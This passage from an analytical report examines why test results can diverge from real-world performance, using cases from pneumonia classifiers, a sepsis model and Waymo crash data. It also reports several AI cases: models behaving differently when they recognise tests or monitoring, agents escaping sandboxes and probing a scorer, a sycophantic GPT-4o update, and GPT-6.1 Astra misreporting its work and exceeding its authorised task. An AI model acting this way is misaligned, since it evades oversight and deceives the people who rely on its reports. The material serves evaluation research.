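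This approach assumes that the remaining signal is too weak to matter, which must be rechecked for each generation of models. It also assumes that past use contains the situations of interest. Ordinary coding sessions include plenty of ignored warnings but no record of a model with real power over people. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes reducing the information about the setting that can influence the model's behaviour. It describes this as a partial safeguard and recommends using it alongside behavioural tests.

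Monitoring after release avoids the need to imitate real use. Road measurements, for example, exposed Volkswagen. A widely used model also handles far more requests than any test could include, so failures too rare to show up in a test may become measurable. But monitoring works only if someone can recognise a failure and stop it before it does serious harm. It also relies on the model behaving the same whether or not it sees signs of monitoring. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model which behaves well because it expects oversight may misbehave when it infers, rightly or wrongly, that there is none. If developers train only on the failures they catch, they may favour models whose failures go unnoticed.

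Santos-Grueiro argues that testers need evidence from inside the model. Two hypotheses that predict the same test outputs may still involve different internal computations, and observing those computations could show which hypothesis is correct. This approach worked in Volkswagen's case, where an analysis published by Moritz Contag and others in 2017 located the switch in the engine software. But engineers had written that switch as a distinct piece of code, while a neural network may spread the equivalent over millions of parameters.

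Internal evidence depends on researchers being able to find the relevant activity and interpret it correctly. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that present tools may not be good enough for robust guarantees, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider behavioural tests the only practically useful kind for now. The Opus 4.6 results are hard to interpret because the same change in behaviour fits both of Anthropic's explanations. Hobbhahn also worries that attempts to remove a model's recognition of tests could make it less visible without making it rarer.

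Dalrymple and colleagues instead propose an approach with three parts: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. If the proof covers every input, it holds even if the system can recognise a test. The guarantee assumes that the model is accurate enough and the specification is right. Both are plausible for a narrow machine such as an insulin pump controller, but nobody has produced either for a general-purpose assistant.

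According to Business Standard, Anthropic intends to maintain several lines of argument in parallel. This helps less if the lines fail together, as with Butler and Finelli's redundant software. Tests and monitoring might fail together, because a model that understands its situation well could recognise both.

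## Observation: systems that passed their tests and then met the world

Some systems have both a test result and a record of how they performed in later use. If the two disagree, at least one of four assumptions has failed: that the test sample was large and fresh enough, that real use has the same distribution as the test, that the scoring was correct, or that the score measured what people wanted.

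### Pneumonia classifiers at other hospitals

A neural network that finds pneumonia in chest X-rays at one hospital may do worse at another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on new X-rays.

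The table gives the AUC (also called AUROC), which here measures how well a network ranks X-rays with pneumonia above those without it. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Trained on | New X-rays from the same source | X-rays from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | Mount Sinai: 0.695 (0.683–0.706); Indiana: 0.725 (0.644–0.807) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | NIH: 0.717 (0.687–0.746); Indiana: 0.756 (0.674–0.838) |
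| Both | 0.931 (0.927–0.936) | Indiana: 0.815 (0.745–0.885) |

All five external scores are lower, and three of the differences are statistically significant. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the confidence intervals there are wide, and a real drop in performance could have gone undetected.

The highest score in the table, 0.931, is also the most misleading. The network trained on both hospitals got that score on their pooled X-rays, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, about the same as the single-hospital networks. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without regard to their lungs, would therefore score 0.861 on the pooled test, but it would not help a doctor whose patients are all in the same hospital.

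The networks could easily have used the hospital as a shortcut. When Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital instead of the disease, it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most small regions of the image alone.

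To test whether networks did use the shortcut, the researchers built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When 99% of the cases were at Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The drop in Indiana could be due to chance, but the gain on the pooled test clearly did not carry over to Indiana.

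The assumption about distribution failed. As with the ink marks around skin lesions, the wrong cue raised the score on ordinary held-out data. The two hospitals also labelled their X-rays differently. Mount Sinai's labels counted a case as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so some of the drop in performance between hospitals may come from how cases were scored. The study was a simulation, and no patient's care depended on these networks.

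Testing at other hospitals doesn't catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, and many of the NIH's X-rays of collapsed lungs show the tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube instead. Such a network might do well at many hospitals but miss collapsed lungs in emergency department patients who haven't been treated yet.

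### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes medical-records software for hospitals, offers a model that repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis and can alert the staff. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. In 2021 Andrew Wong and others tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of stays.

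*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for outside evaluations of the first version. The lowest is slightly worse than guessing, and the highest matches Epic's best figure. A hospital could not have predicted from any single AUC how well the model would work on its own patients.

One likely reason is that hospitals differ in their patients and records, which makes this partly a failure of distribution. The results also depend on scoring, because researchers have to decide what counts as sepsis and which of the model's many predictions to judge. They often use each patient's highest score during the stay. But a nurse sees the scores one at a time, and the model has many more chances to raise a false alarm for a patient who stays three weeks than for one who leaves after two days.

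Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it is trained locally and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. Local training should reduce the distribution shift, and the new definition changes what the model counts as a case.

In 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for this version, from 227,091 hospital stays in four large American health systems. These are better than most results for the first version, but the hospitals and the definition of sepsis had also changed. The study also found large differences between institutions and many false alarms.

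A model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms because most patients don't have sepsis. For example, suppose 30 of every 1,000 patients develop it, and an alert catches 80% of them and goes off wrongly for 10% of the rest. The staff will get 24 correct alerts and 97 false ones. If they start to ignore the alerts, patients may get no benefit from the model, even if it ranks them well. Hospitals commonly adopt such tools without checking them on their own patients. The study recommends that each hospital do this check and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

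### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that its offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared prompts, had generally looked good. The company had also run A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one, and the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

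None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over these informal checks.

The A/B tests had the right distribution, because the participants were real users asking their own questions. But the tests measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The assumption about the goal therefore failed, and a larger trial of the same kind would probably have shown an even clearer preference for the update.

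The same proxy had affected training, because the update gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, copied in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This diagnosis fits the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models, but it is the company's own judgement, not the result of a published experiment.

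In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to train against sycophancy, expand its evaluations and let more users try models before release. An outside summary, *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, adds that problems with a model's behaviour can now block a release even when its metrics look good, that volunteers can test some models early, and that hands-on checks count for more. Human judgement may catch faults that nobody has written a test for, but outsiders can't easily check how a company uses it.

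### Agents that studied the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke out of their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated in August with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

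The assumption about scoring failed here, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks. The record of what the agents did is more certain than the conclusion about their motive, which the investigators had to infer. Three people did the work on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days.

### Driverless cars on the road

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes how far they travel, so researchers can calculate crash rates. Its latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%), and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (87% to 99%).

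These researchers work for Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison, which was still a preprint in July 2026. The main difficulty was that driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact to the federal government, while people report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted the 22% that they marked "yes" or "maybe".

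Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The table compares them with human drivers' crashes in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. A ratio below 1 favours Waymo.

| Crashes | Waymo's total | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
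| With non-fatal injuries | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's overall advantage over human drivers is much too large to be luck. The evidence is weaker for particular kinds of crash, and three collisions with cyclists are too few to show whether Waymo did better or worse.

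Waymo's own figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles. Waymo counts injuries more broadly than the institute does, adds an allowance for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its injury crash rates are 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, both more than twice the institute's figures, but the ratio is 0.18, almost the same as the institute's 0.19. The two analyses are not independent, because both use the same crash reports and Waymo's mileage data, but the ratio doesn't seem to depend much on these choices of method.

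Some of the difference in injuries is because driverless cars are often empty. In the institute's data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint about automated driving systems (ADS), reports that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with people inside raises the 28% to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Empty cars don't affect the institute's ratio for all crashes, because they can still crash. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and its own airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

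The record can't yet show whether the fleet has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. At the human rate in the institute's data, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet with the same rate would have a one in three chance of having none. Waymo says even its present mileage is too short for a separate comparison of deaths, which is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's calculations.

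Within its limits, the favourable result is strong because it measures outcomes people care about in the conditions where they use the cars. It applies to one company, mainly on city streets without much snow. It also compares Waymo with the average of all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, who are easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver.

### A model that failed before release

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The details come mostly from a *Wall Street Journal* report. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) says the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised task without asking. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse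 on two safety evaluations, which the *Wall Street Journal* did not name.

The model had also become less likely to stop before a task was complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A test that measured only completed tasks would have supported release, much as the user trials supported the GPT-4o update, but this time OpenAI was also measuring what had got worse.

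The tests exposed these faults before any public release. But because OpenAI didn't release the model, nobody can compare the test results with its behaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI also hasn't published the failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the faults were or whether the company would have held back a model with slightly smaller ones. The faults it found also don't show how many it missed, particularly if the model could recognise some of the tests.

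Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. If developers use the same two evaluations to train or choose those versions, passing them will be weaker evidence than the original failure was.

### Which cases people hear about

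These cases don't show how often a good test score leads to good results in use, because they aren't a random sample. Failures attract more attention than systems that work. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down the programmes involved, although such events may not represent the wider record. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged one. Similarly, a hospital whose sepsis model works as promised has less to publish than one whose model fails.

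Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, but other operators publish little or none, so a company with a poor safety record can avoid comparison by withholding its mileage. Jang gets around this problem by comparing the kinds of crashes driverless and human-driven cars have, which doesn't require mileage. But this method can't show which cars crash more often.

Operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to read them and compared its answers with separate data on which part of each car was hit. These contact data indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model gave the same answer for only 7 of them. Jang concludes that the model had adopted the operators' framing. He relied on the contact data instead to analyze who hit whom.

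For a fairer estimate, researchers would choose the systems before the results were known, such as every model that a group of hospitals bought in a given year. They would then follow all of them, including those that nobody complained about.

### Missing comparisons and moving targets

Even a complete record of a system in use rarely shows what would have happened without it. Nobody randomly assigned Waymo's passengers to driverless taxis or human drivers, so researchers have to adjust for differences in streets and traffic as well as they can. OpenAI's A/B tests had a comparison group, but they measured the wrong thing.

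In hospitals, the response to a prediction can change whether it comes true. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the records may count the alert as false, which makes a useful model look worse than it is. The second Epic model might also look better than it is, because its inputs include the drugs and procedures that a patient has already received, so it could get credit for recognising patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. If hospitals judged it ethical, they could separate these effects by showing the alerts for a random half of patients and comparing how the two groups fare.

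Deployed systems also change while people observe them. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because a single version would have too few crashes to analyse, so its record is an average over past versions and not a direct test of the software now on the road. In the institute's data, the crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. The drop could reflect better software, a change in the mix of cities, or chance, since there were only 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second. The measurements can change too. In June 2025 the federal government raised the threshold for reporting driverless-car crashes, so a drop in the raw count after that date wouldn't show that the cars had become safer.
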